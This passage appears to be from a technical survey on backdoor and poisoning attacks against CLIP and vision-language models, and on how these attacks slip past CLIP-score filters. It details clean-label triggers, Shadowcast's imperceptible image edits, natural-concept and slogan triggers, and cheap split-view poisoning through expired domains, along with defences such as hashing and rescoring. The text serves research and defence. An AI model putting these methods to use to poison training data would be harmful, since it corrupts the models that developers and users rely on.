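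CLIP's training loss helps to explain this. Schuhmann and colleagues point out that during training the similarity served only to express how likely a pairing was, and they call its use in filtering a heuristic. The loss compares similarities with one another and doesn't fix their overall level. Suppose a caption's similarity to every picture in the batch rises by the same amount c. In the half of the loss that covers captions, its term becomes

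$$\frac{e^{(s_{kk}+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_{jk}+c)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

and c cancels out. The other half does penalise the rise, because the caption becomes a stronger wrong answer for the other pictures, but evidently not enough to remove the effect. A fixed threshold, however, treats the extra c as better agreement.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a term that is large when the picture or the caption matches many others:

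$$\text{adjusted score}_i=s_{ii}-\frac{\tau}{2}\left[\log\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+\log\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}\right]$$

The first sum compares picture i with the captions in a random batch, and the second compares caption i with the pictures. They average the result over ten batches. On a 128-million-pair DataComp pool, filtering by the adjusted score matched or beat filtering by the plain score, whatever share of the pool they kept. The correction should lower the deer's score, because its caption contains the word "photo". It probably does little against the consistent poison, whose caption is specific and correct. *Devil in the Number* (2023) found that numbers and bracketed text in captions also strongly influence the score, and masks such text before scoring.

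The score misses many smaller errors in a caption. *When Cultures Meet* (2025), a paper on image generation, describes the score as largely insensitive to word order and negation, and biased towards large or central objects. If so, "a table with no bananas" may score nearly as well as "a table with bananas" for the same photo. The score can also be high when the right objects appear in the wrong arrangement. A small patch in the corner that no caption mentions probably changes it very little.

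*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) compared CLIP scores with human ratings of how well generated pictures matched their text. The two agreed poorly on pairs that people rated as well matched. This would be expected if CLIP scores can detect gross mismatches but can't rank good captions by quality. That limitation favours an attacker whose captions are mostly true.

In long captions, an error may have no effect on the score. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) used ViT-B/32 to score 22,000 real captions and a perturbed version of each. The median score fell only from 0.303 to 0.294, so at least half of the perturbed captions would pass a threshold of 0.28. In 43% of cases, the change came after the 77th token and the score stayed the same. These captions averaged 150 words, far longer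 than most alt text, so the result applies more to datasets with machine-written descriptions. Even within the limit, *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that pretrained CLIP models give more weight to the beginning of a caption and to sentences that summarise the picture. A CLIP model trained on long captions would overlook the same text, but an image generator with a different text encoder might learn from it.

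The choice of photo matters too. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that filtering generated images by CLIP score favours typical examples of each class over unusual ones, so an attacker who needs pictures of bananas can choose typical ones.

### The poisoning rate after filtering

A filter can remove many poisoned pairs and still leave the dataset with a higher poisoning rate. To see why, let a pool of N pairs have poisoning rate p, and let the filter keep a share $k_p$ of the poisoned pairs and a share $k_c$ of the clean ones. It then keeps $pNk_p$ poisoned pairs and $(1-p)Nk_c$ clean pairs, so the new rate is

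$$p'=\frac{p\,k_p}{p\,k_p+(1-p)\,k_c}\approx p\cdot\frac{k_p}{k_c}$$

The approximation holds because p is tiny, so the first term in the denominator is negligible and 1 − p is almost 1. In standard terms, $k_p$ is 1 minus the recall and $k_c$ is 1 minus the false positive rate.

In an invented example, a dataset has 100 million pairs, 10,000 of them poisoned, and a filter keeps 30% of the clean pairs. If the attack is crude, 2% of the poisoned pairs pass the filter; if it is careful, 60% do.

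| | Before filtering | After, 2% of poison kept | After, 60% of poison kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 10,000 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Clean pairs | 99,990,000 | 29,997,000 | 29,997,000 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.01% | 0.00067% | 0.02% |

The poisoning rate falls to a fifteenth of its original value in the first case but doubles in the second, even though the filter removed 4,000 poisoned pairs. When the filter keeps 30% of the clean pairs, removing 70% of the poisoned pairs leaves the rate unchanged, as discarding pairs at random would.

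The doubled rate doesn't necessarily make the attack twice as strong. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share, and here the filter reduced that number. But developers often fix the amount of training in advance and repeat a smaller dataset more often, as DataComp does. If training always uses 100 million examples, it includes 10,000 poisoned examples without the filter. With the filter, each pair appears about 3.3 times, so the 6,000 remaining poisoned pairs appear about 20,000 times in total. Repeats may teach the model less than new pairs would, so the attack is probably about as strong as one with between 6,000 and 20,000 distinct poisoned pairs, each used once.

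It is reasonable to assume that the filter keeps 60% of the poison. *Who's in and who's out?* applied the DataComp rule to a pool of 12.8 million pairs. The rule kept 30% of all pairs, but 48% of a sample with English captions and 61% of the pairs whose captions mentioned "woman" or "women". If a consistent poison in English passed as often as other pairs with English captions, the poisoning rate would rise by a factor of 0.48/0.30, or 1.6. An attacker who chooses good photos and accurate captions should get a larger share of the poison through.

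### Overlapping scores

Clean pairs have a wide range of scores because the web contains both careful descriptions and captions like "Saturday, part 2". Mismatched poison tends to score in the lower part of this range, among clean pairs with poor alt text, and consistent poison tends to score in the upper part. Chen and colleagues identify substantial overlap between clean and poisoned scores as a central weakness of CLIP-score detection, and argue that a fixed threshold can't reliably classify pairs where the two overlap.

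The next table shows the errors that the overlap causes. The first two columns assume the DataComp pool is clean and use the thresholds that Gadre's team measured on it with ViT-B/32. The other columns are illustrative and assume bell-shaped score distributions with a standard deviation of 0.04, centred on 0.18 for mismatched poison and 0.30 for consistent poison.

| Threshold | Clean pairs kept | Mismatched poison kept | Consistent poison kept | Change in poisoning rate, consistent poison |
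|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.193 | 90% | 37% | 99.6% | × 1.1 |
| 0.247 | 50% | 4.7% | 91% | × 1.8 |
| 0.281 | 30% | 0.6% | 68% | × 2.3 |
| 0.300 | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | × 2.5 |
| 0.325 | 10% | 0.01% | 27% | × 2.7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.193 to 0.281 cuts the share of mismatched poison that survives from 37% to less than 1%, but it also discards two thirds of the clean pairs that passed before. Many of those pairs had captions too poor to be useful, so the trade is attractive on a raw web crawl. If the dataset had already been cleaned, most of the discarded pairs would be good.

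When the captions of poisoned pairs match their images, a stricter threshold removes some of the poisoned pairs but a larger share of the clean ones, so poison makes up more of the remaining data. Rejecting the highest-scoring pairs as well would remove some of the poison, but also the clean pairs with the best captions.

### AUROC and the choice of threshold

A detector's AUROC can be close to 1 and still hide this problem, because it averages recall over every possible threshold. If f is the false positive rate, then

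$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \text{recall}(f)\,df$$

Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, object that AUC gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. It averages recall over all false positive rates, including 90%, although makers of antivirus software, for example, can tolerate a rate of about 0.01% at most.

*A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019), which looks for intrusions in computer logs, gives an extreme case. If all the attacks rank between 900 and 1,000 in a list of 200,000 items, the AUROC exceeds 0.995, but an analyst who can check only the top 500 would find none of them.

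An average over several attacks can be just as misleading. Suppose one attacker plants 9,000 mismatched pairs that all look more suspicious than any clean pair, and another plants 1,000 consistent pairs that rank at random among the clean ones. The overall AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A filter set to discard 5% of the clean pairs removes all of the first attacker's pairs but keeps 950 of the second's. If the consistent pairs looked less suspicious than typical clean pairs, even more would get through.

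Even when the attack is crude, catching the last few poisoned pairs may also mean discarding many clean ones. In one test by Chen and colleagues, the CLIP score had an AUROC of 0.9964 against a patch attack, but removing every poisoned pair meant removing 34.11% of the clean ones. The test used CC3M, which its makers had already cleaned, so this would mean losing about a third of a good dataset. A developer who discards 70% of a raw crawl anyway could accept that loss.

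Škvára and colleagues prefer measures that focus on low false positive rates, such as recall at a fixed false positive rate. They also found that comparisons between detectors are informative only if the test anomalies resemble those found in use. A good result on patch attacks with false captions is therefore poor evidence about attacks with true captions, whichever measure the tester reports.

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how rare the poison is, so AUROC doesn't either. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends also looking at precision, which here is the share of removed pairs that are poisoned. In a small example from the paper, a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 had a precision of 0.6 when half the cases were positive, but only 0.33 when a quarter were.

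In web data, a far smaller share of the discarded pairs is poisoned. In the illustration with 100 million pairs, roughly one discarded pair in 7,000 is poisoned when the filter catches 98% of the poison, and one in 17,500 when it catches only 40%. Someone who inspected a few hundred discarded pairs would probably find no poison in either case, and so couldn't tell whether the filter had stopped an attack or missed most of it.

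## Poisoned pairs whose image and caption agree

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to repeat the same association across many training pairs, but every caption can still accurately describe its image. A CLIP-score filter removes pairs whose captions don't match their images, so it may not remove any of the poisoned pairs.

### What an attack needs from its pairs

Li and colleagues give this argument a mathematical form. Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose a developer trains one model on the clean pairs alone and another on the clean and poisoned pairs together. The attack succeeds if J is higher for the second model by at least some amount κ. Li's team write the difference as a sum:

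$$\Delta J = R+\epsilon\sum_{z} I(z)\;\ge\;\kappa$$

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and z is a pattern that several poisoned pairs share, such as a patch that always appears with the word "banana". The contribution I(z) is the share of poisoned pairs that contain the pattern, multiplied by the average effect of one such pair on J. The remainder R covers interactions between pairs and the approximation error from treating each pair's effect as small and separate.

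If R is smaller than κ in size, the remainder can't make the attack succeed by itself. At least one pattern must then contribute a minimum amount:

$$\max_z I(z)\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|Z|}$$

where |Z| is the number of different patterns. Halving the poisoning rate doubles this minimum. The attacker can reach it by concentrating the poisoned pairs on one pattern or by making each pair's effect stronger. The formula sets no condition on how well any caption fits its picture.

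So an attack can succeed even if every poisoned pair has a normal CLIP score. But accurate captions probably do cost the attacker something, because of the way CLIP's loss works. Take a picture whose own caption currently gets probability p, and let s be the similarity between the two. In the half of the loss that covers pictures, the effect of s on that picture's penalty is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

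so training pushes the similarity up harder when p is low. In the invented batch of three pairs that illustrated the loss earlier, the deer photo had a p of 0.90 with its true caption and one third with the banana caption. The push is about 6.5 times as strong for the mismatched pair. A pair that already fits leaves the model less to learn, and the attacker has to make up for this with more pairs.

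Li's team also tested whether poisoned pairs have lower CLIP scores when the attack works well. They made weaker versions of five attacks designed to keep each pair plausible, with the same share of poisoned pairs in every version of an attack. The last column below shows how far the median CLIP score of the strongest version's poisoned pairs falls below the clean median, as a fraction of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the clean scores).

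| Attack | Success, weakest version | Success, strongest version | Median CLIP score below clean median |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 8.0% | 69.8% | 0.03 |
| Shadowcast | 10.0% | 97.2% | 0.55 |
| MP-Nav | 9.0% | 94.3% | −0.02 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.4% | 79.9% | 0.13 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 10.0% | 100.0% | 0.04 |

In four of the five attacks, the typical poisoned pair scored almost the same as the typical clean one. The Shadowcast pairs scored somewhat lower, but if the clean scores are roughly symmetric, nearly a quarter of the clean pairs scored even lower. The BadCLIP row is doubtful because a CLIP-score filter removed almost all of that attack's poison in the same paper's main comparison.

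These attacks all keep their pairs plausible, but they differ in which part of the pair the attacker leaves unchanged, and so in what the attacker needs to carry them out.

### A trigger on pictures that already show the target

The clean-label attack adds only the trigger, so the CLIP score probably stays about as high as it was for the original photo and caption.

The encoder can already use the bananas to match the photo to its caption, but it can always increase the similarity between the two a little more by also using the patch. When the attacker later puts the patch on a photo of a deer with no bananas in it, the attack works only if the patch alone has become a strong enough sign of bananas.

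Experiments by Huang and colleagues give the best available measure of how much harder the attack is when captions match their images. On a ResNet-50, matching pairs reached 95.0% success at a poisoning rate of 0.07%, compared with a rate of 0.01% for the patch with false captions. On ViT-B/16, matching pairs reached only 19.0% success.

The factor of seven is rough. For most of the attacks, Huang's team used a coarse search to find the lowest workable poisoning rate, so the true minimum for the clean-label attack could be somewhat lower. The two attacks' captions also differ in variety as well as accuracy. The mismatched pairs had captions in a few fixed forms, while the clean-label pairs kept the varied captions that came with the pictures. Huang's team suggest that the fixed forms give the model a strong keyword to learn from. They use this to explain why one detection method failed on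 clean-label poison, but it would also make the mismatched attack more efficient. The clean-label attack may therefore need more poison partly because its captions are more varied.

The ViT-B/16 figures are harder to compare because the two attacks used different poisoning rates. The mismatched patch attack, which nearly always worked on that encoder, used a rate of 0.1%, while the clean-label attack used 0.07% and succeeded 19.0% of the time. The difference in rates seems too small to explain the drop in success, so the accurate captions probably account for much of it. The encoder wasn't resistant to backdoors in general, since a faint overlay of a second picture, with false captions, succeeded 95.8% of the time, more often than on the ResNet-50. Nobody has shown that clean-label poison fails on ViT-B/16 at higher rates, and 0.07% is a small share of a dataset.

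Clean-label poisoning also limits the attacker's choice of target. It can't make a model misread one particular dog photo as a banana, because that photo would need a false caption. The attacker must also have enough pictures of the target with suitable captions. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, found that in a collection of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes couldn't supply even 30 suitable captions. An attacker who runs a website can publish new pictures and write captions for them. One who takes over expired domains has to use captions already in the dataset's list, which may have too few for a rare target.

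### Pictures altered to resemble another concept

Every picture in clean-label poison contains the trigger, which is an obvious mark. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack with no trigger and no visible mark. In one example, the attack makes a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. A poisoned pair consists of a photo of Biden and a caption that correctly describes it and names him, so a person who checked the pair would find nothing wrong.

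The attacker changes the pixels of a photo of Biden by amounts too small to notice, but large enough to move its embedding close to that of a photo of Trump. During training, the model therefore receives something like the embedding of a Trump photo together with text about Biden, and it learns to connect the two. When a user later shows it an ordinary photo of Trump, the model identifies the man as Biden. The attacker doesn't need to alter the user's picture or question.

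Xu's team tested this on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins a vision encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. They trained it further on 3,500 detailed picture descriptions plus varying numbers of poisoned pairs. With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data, the model gave the attacker's answer more than 60% of the time. With 50, it did so more than 95% of the time for Trump and Biden, and more than 80% of the time in a second task, where it mistook a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light. Its scores on two standard visual question-answering tests barely changed.

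In two other tasks, the attacker wanted a misleading description instead of a wrong name. In one, the poisoned model described junk food as healthy and nutritious. In the other, it described children playing video games as doing something good for their physical health. Xu's team used a language model to judge these answers, and its verdicts matched those of human raters 99% of the time. The raters also found the poisoned model's answers coherent. The video-game result needs some caution because a model trained only on clean data also gave the attacker's kind of answer for about half of the test pictures.

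Whether a CLIP score reveals the altered picture depends on the encoder that computes it. If a filter used the encoder that the attacker had fooled, it would compare an embedding close to Trump's with a caption about Biden, and the score should fall. A different encoder may represent the altered photo much as it represents the original, and the pair would then score well because the caption matches what the photo visibly shows. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a CLIP-score filter removed none of the Shadowcast pairs. The pairs' median score was slightly low, possibly because the alteration partly affected the scoring model too, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

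The attacker's main constraint is that the alteration has to suit the encoder of the model under attack. In the first experiments, Xu's team had access to that encoder, which is realistic when a developer builds on a public one. They then prepared the poison with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, whose vision encoders differ from LLaVA's. The attack became weaker overall but generally still worked. More poison made it stronger in every case except the junk-food task with poison prepared on MiniGPT-v2. Routine image processing didn't reliably stop the attack, which survived random resizing and cropping in all four tasks and JPEG compression in three.

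These results come from fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a small dataset, and they may not carry over to training CLIP from scratch. Xu's team kept the vision encoder fixed while LLaVA trained, so an altered picture had the same misleading embedding throughout. When CLIP is trained from scratch, the image encoder starts out untrained and changes at every step, so an attacker would have to prepare pictures that mislead an encoder that doesn't exist yet. The success with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 suggests that some of the effect might survive, but their encoders were also already trained. The 50 poisoned pairs also made up 1.4% of the data, about 140 times the rate in the patch attack on CLIP, although the patch attack used more pairs.

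Human checking is more realistic for fine-tuning datasets than for web crawls, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and developers choose them with more care. Xu's team give this as a reason for an attacker to prefer matching pairs. They leave defences, including filtering, to later work.

### A natural concept or word as the trigger

An attacker can also leave the picture unchanged and use something already in it as the trigger. *C2 Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the trigger is water. The attacker picks training pictures in which water is prominent, such as a duck on a lake, and labels them "boat". The trained model then tends to classify any picture with a lot of water as a boat.

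This poison is only partly consistent, because the picture is genuine and related to boats but doesn't show one. Hu's team also worked in an easier setting than web poisoning. They fine-tuned a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder, using class labels without captions, and assumed that the attacker controls the training. Their main experiments used a poisoning rate of 1%. The attack is therefore weak evidence about what someone could achieve by posting pictures on a website.

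The idea came from an experiment with an ordinary patch. Hu's team fine-tuned two CLIP classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, one on clean data and one on data with a patch backdoor. They then listed the five concepts represented most strongly by each of four attention heads, which are small components of the image encoder. In the clean model, adding the patch to the test pictures hardly changed these lists. In the backdoored model, the patch entirely changed the lists for two heads, left a third with only one of its five concepts, and didn't change the fourth. Hu's team conclude that a backdoor works by changing which concepts are active inside the model, and that an attacker could therefore use a natural concept directly. The result fits their explanation, although four heads are a small sample.

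In the test by Li and colleagues, a CLIP-score filter removed only about 1% of the attack's poisoned pairs, a smaller share than it removed of the clean pairs. This is surprising because the filter should catch wrong labels, at least when the picture has little to do with the label. Water in an image may make "boat" more plausible than most wrong labels would be, though this probably isn't the whole explanation. The result also comes from CIFAR-10, so it is weak evidence of how a web photo with a false caption would score.

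The attacker's main disadvantage is having less control over when the backdoor operates. A patch appears only where the attacker puts it, but lakes and rivers are in many people's photos, and the model will misclassify those too. Hu's team count the model as behaving normally if it is accurate on pictures without the trigger concept, but a developer whose test set included ducks on water could notice the errors. Choosing a rarer concept reduces this risk but leaves fewer suitable training pictures.

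The same approach works with text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, use words that people write anyway as triggers, so a user can set off the backdoor with a normal request. They tested the attack on visual question answering and on composed image retrieval, where a user searches with a picture and a sentence describing how the result should differ from it. According to Li and colleagues, the attack combines the trigger word with slight changes to the training pictures, so it also resembles Shadowcast. Zhang and colleagues can adjust how often the attack succeeds. An attacker might want a lower rate to stay unnoticed, since the model would otherwise go wrong nearly every time someone used a common word.

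### A true caption with an added phrase

In the last kind of poisoned pair, the attacker changes the caption but keeps its original meaning. For example, an attacker could take a photo of a dog on a beach, captioned "a brown dog runs along the beach", and add a soft drink slogan to the end of the caption. The description is still accurate, and the slogan looks like the commercial text common in web captions. If enough captions for dog photos include the same slogan, a captioning model trained on them may learn to add it whenever it describes a dog.

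In 2025, Shen and colleagues published Concept-Guided Backdoor, an attack that resembles this example. It uses a concept that occurs naturally in pictures to make a captioning model produce a chosen phrase. When Li and colleagues tested it, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in one comparison and about 68% in another, so its strength seems to depend considerably on the set-up. They also tested BadCLIP, which connects a visual trigger to the target's text while keeping natural captions.

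CLIP scores the caption as a whole, and most of the words still fit the picture, so a pair that scored well before the phrase was added will often still pass the threshold. If the original caption is long enough, the added phrase may fall after the 77th token, where CLIP's text encoder cuts the caption off, and then it can't affect the score. The filter in Li's comparison removed about 8% of the Concept-Guided pairs, not much more than the 5% of clean pairs. This result also concerns fine-tuning, on pictures with captions written by people. In a raw web crawl, where captions are often poor, an accurate sentence with a slogan at the end would probably rank well above the average pair.

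The attacker has to repeat the phrase, or a few variants of it, in many captions. This repetition doesn't show up in the score of a single pair, but a developer could find it by counting phrases across the dataset. Varying the wording makes the phrase harder to count, but it probably also weakens the attack, because the model then has to learn several associations from fewer examples each. The result is also easy to notice, since the phrase appears in the model's output.

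A false caption that sounds natural is different from an accurate caption with something added. Yao and colleagues' poisoning attack pairs a picture of one class with fluent, detailed captions that describe another class. A language model predicts these captions more easily than the original web texts, with an average perplexity of 409 against 755. On CC3M, the attack worked on 23 of 24 chosen pictures, with 35 captions for each. But the pairs are still mismatched, so the captions' fluency gave little protection against Li's CLIP-score filter, which removed more than nine tenths of the pairs.

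### The birthday-cake backdoor in CC3M

The attacks above are experiments, but Huang and colleagues found what appears to be a backdoor that nobody planted. They took the original CC3M dataset, with no poison added, ranked its pictures by how isolated their embeddings were from their neighbours, and inspected the top of the list by hand. Some of these pictures were placeholders with a notice that the image was no longer available. A large group of others looked similar and all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon."

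These cake pictures appeared 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the dataset. That is roughly three times the poisoning rate of the successful patch attack and half that of the clean-label attack. Huang's team suspected that the repetition had produced a backdoor triggered by the pictures' appearance.

To test this, they adapted Neural Cleanse, a technique for finding triggers in trained models. Their method searches for a pattern that makes the model give the suspected answer when placed on unrelated pictures. They applied it to their own CLIP model, trained on CC3M, and to a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The public model has a ResNet-50 image encoder and was trained on CC12M.

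The search recovered a birthday-cake pattern from both models. When Huang's team placed each pattern on ImageNet test images and ran zero-shot classification, the attack success rate was 92.38% on their own model and 98.92% on the public one. By these figures, the accidental backdoor works about as well as the deliberate clean-label attack on a ResNet-50.

The count of 798 pairs is for CC3M, but the public model was trained on CC12M, a larger collection of the same kind. CC12M presumably contains similar cake pictures, since the search found a similar pattern, but their number could be quite different. So the higher success rate doesn't show that the same 798 pairs had a stronger effect on the public model.

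A high success rate is also weaker evidence for a recovered pattern than for a patch that an attacker chose in advance. The method searches for whatever pattern works best, and it can often find an effective one even in a model without a backdoor. The pattern's resemblance to the cake pictures therefore matters because it connects the pattern to the repeated pairs. The case would be stronger if the same search had a lower success rate for a caption that isn't repeated, and if the pattern stopped working on a model trained without the cake pairs.

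The caption on the birthday cake pictures appears to be accurate, and no single pair looks harmful. One picture of a cake with number candles would teach a model something true about birthday cakes. The harm seems to come from repetition, because hundreds of similar pictures with identical text tie a particular visual pattern very tightly to one caption.

Removing exact duplicates might not have prevented this. The deduplication methods used for the DataComp pool keep pairs with the same caption if their images or URLs differ enough. A cap of 20,000 pairs per keyword, as in the original CLIP dataset, would also have left all 798 in place unless many other captions matched the same keyword.

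Huang's team reported no CLIP scores for the cake pairs, so the pairs might not pass a CLIP-score filter. But most of them probably would, because a caption that names a birthday cake and its number-shaped candles should score well with a picture of them.

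## Images that change after scoring, and flaws in the scoring model

Most large public datasets are lists of links, so a picture can change after the filter scores it and before the model trains on it. The CLIP model used for scoring also learned from web data, which may have contained poison. In either case, even crude poison with a false caption can pass the filter, and changing the threshold won't fix the problem.

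### An old score for a new picture

Suppose a dataset builder finds a captioned photo of bananas on a small grocer's website. The image and caption score 0.31, and the builder publishes the picture's address, caption and score. A year later the grocer closes and lets the domain name expire. An attacker buys the name and puts the deer photo with the patch at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the deer, along with the banana caption and a stored score of 0.31. The new pair would score perhaps 0.17 if someone scored it again.

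Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the builder and the later user see different pictures at the same address. The attacker can't edit the captions or add rows to the list. But the list includes every address that users will visit, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which pages a crawler will collect. The poison also reaches every later download while the attacker keeps the domain.

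Carlini's team measured how many pictures an attacker could take over in ten datasets. Seven consist of image-text pairs, and three are older sets of faces labelled with names. The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain, once in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups showed that it didn't exist. They then checked which expired domains were for sale, left out those held by squatters, and ranked the rest by pictures per dollar.

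| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Pictures an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | at least 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | at least 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
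| CC12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | not reported |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

The old face datasets have lost the most domains, but new datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out while the study was under way, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000. Its builders had taken nearly a year to collect it, so some of the domains they collected first had expired before anyone could download the list.

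Carlini and colleagues estimate that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. The estimate is for the cheapest images, whatever their captions. An attacker who wants captions about bananas has fewer domains to choose from and would probably pay more for each useful image, but would need far fewer than 40,000.

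The team's own training test gives a better idea of the cost of a working attack. It had a 60% success rate, with a budget of $1,000 for domains covering all ten targeted classes. In the same training run, the team tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and succeeded with about nine pictures in ten. The planted pairs in both tests were mismatched, such as an unrelated photo with captions about apples. A CLIP-score filter would probably have removed many of them, but LAION had scored the pictures that were previously at those web addresses.

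This kind of attack also works only if people still download the pictures. To count downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error, and logged the traffic for a year. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on their domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this strict test, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. People rarely download the billion-picture datasets whole, but they do use smaller selections from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and these can also contain poisoned links.

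### The search for real attacks

Carlini's team also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original files for CC3M. Among domains with more than ten images, one fitted the description, and it belonged to a squatter who returned an advertisement for every image request. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded the images.

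LAION-400M was harder to check because only the CLIP embeddings of the original pictures remained. The researchers counted a picture as changed if the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99. By this measure, 175 million pictures, more than 40% of the dataset, had changed by April 2022, and 183 million had changed by August. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none appeared malicious.

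They found no evidence of a real attack. This suggests that neither dataset suffered a large one, but a sample of a few thousand out of 5.6 million could have missed an attacker with a handful of domains. A small patch might also leave the similarity above 0.99. The LAION comparison ended in August 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks.

### Cryptographic hashes

The remedy that Carlini and colleagues propose is to publish a fingerprint of each picture along with its address. A cryptographic hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The builder computes H(x) for the picture x at the time of scoring. A user who later receives the file x′ keeps it only if

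$$H(x')=H(x)$$

This stops split-view poisoning, since the attacker can no longer substitute any picture at all. But websites change their pictures for harmless reasons too. They resize them, crop them, compress them again or upload sharper versions, and every one of these changes fails the check. The team compared the CC3M files from 2018 with a download of the same links in 2023:

| CC3M pictures | Number |
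|---|---|
| In the original download | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

A user who required matching hashes would discard 62% of the CC3M images still available. The dataset was five years old by then, so the loss should be smaller for a newer one, but developers who want as much data as possible have a reason to skip the check. According to Carlini's team, LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

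A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when a picture is only resized or compressed, and COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check gives much weaker protection than a stricter one.

Only some datasets have adopted cryptographic hashes of their images. When the study began, only PubFig and FaceScrub had published them, and most of the popular download scripts for those two datasets ignored the hashes. LAION-5B had hashes of the URLs and captions, which don't protect the images. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added image hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared,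 including OBELISC, still had no hashes.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new security flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. Both points seem fair, because the protection is old and well understood but helps only the people who use it.

LAION-400M's hashes were added years later, and its builders hadn't kept the original files, so the hashes probably describe pictures from a later download. If an attacker had already replaced a picture by then, the replacement would match the hash and pass as genuine. This is less worrying because the search for attacks found none, but hashing each file when it is scored, as the DataComp team did, would be safer.

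### Scoring the pictures again

A developer who can't accept the losses from hashing can compute the CLIP scores again after downloading. This would also remove pairs whose picture has turned into an error notice or an advertisement, so it improves quality as well as security. These are the results to expect for a pair whose caption describes bananas:

| What happened to the picture | New CLIP score | SHA-256 check |
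|---|---|---|
| The site resized it | Kept | Discarded |
| The site replaced it with an advertisement | Probably discarded | Discarded |
| An attacker replaced it with the patched deer | Probably discarded | Discarded |
| An attacker added the patch to the same banana photo | Probably kept | Discarded |
| An attacker replaced it with another banana photo that has the patch | Probably kept | Discarded |
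| An attacker had posted the patched banana photo before the crawl | Kept | Kept |

Rescoring would therefore stop the crude form of the attack, including most of what Carlini's team trained on, without discarding every resized picture. Rescoring fails once the attacker makes the new picture fit the old caption. This is easy because the dataset lists the captions and their scores. The attacker can pick pairs with high scores, download the original pictures, add the trigger and serve the results from the same addresses.

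*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) supports this with measurements on a related attack, which teaches an image generator to add a company's logo that nobody asked for. The attacker edits the logo into existing training pictures so that it looks natural. The edits didn't significantly change the pictures' CLIP scores, and the paper notes that an attacker can get past a CLIP filter by starting with pictures that already score well. In a test with 25 edited pictures and 25 originals, people rarely noticed the edits, although they easily spotted pasted-on logos. The language model GPT-4o rejected the edited pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals.

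The new score must also come from the exact file used in training. A web server can send different pictures to different visitors, so an attacker could show a harmless one during checking and the poisoned one later. A developer can avoid this by downloading the images once, then scoring and training on those same files.

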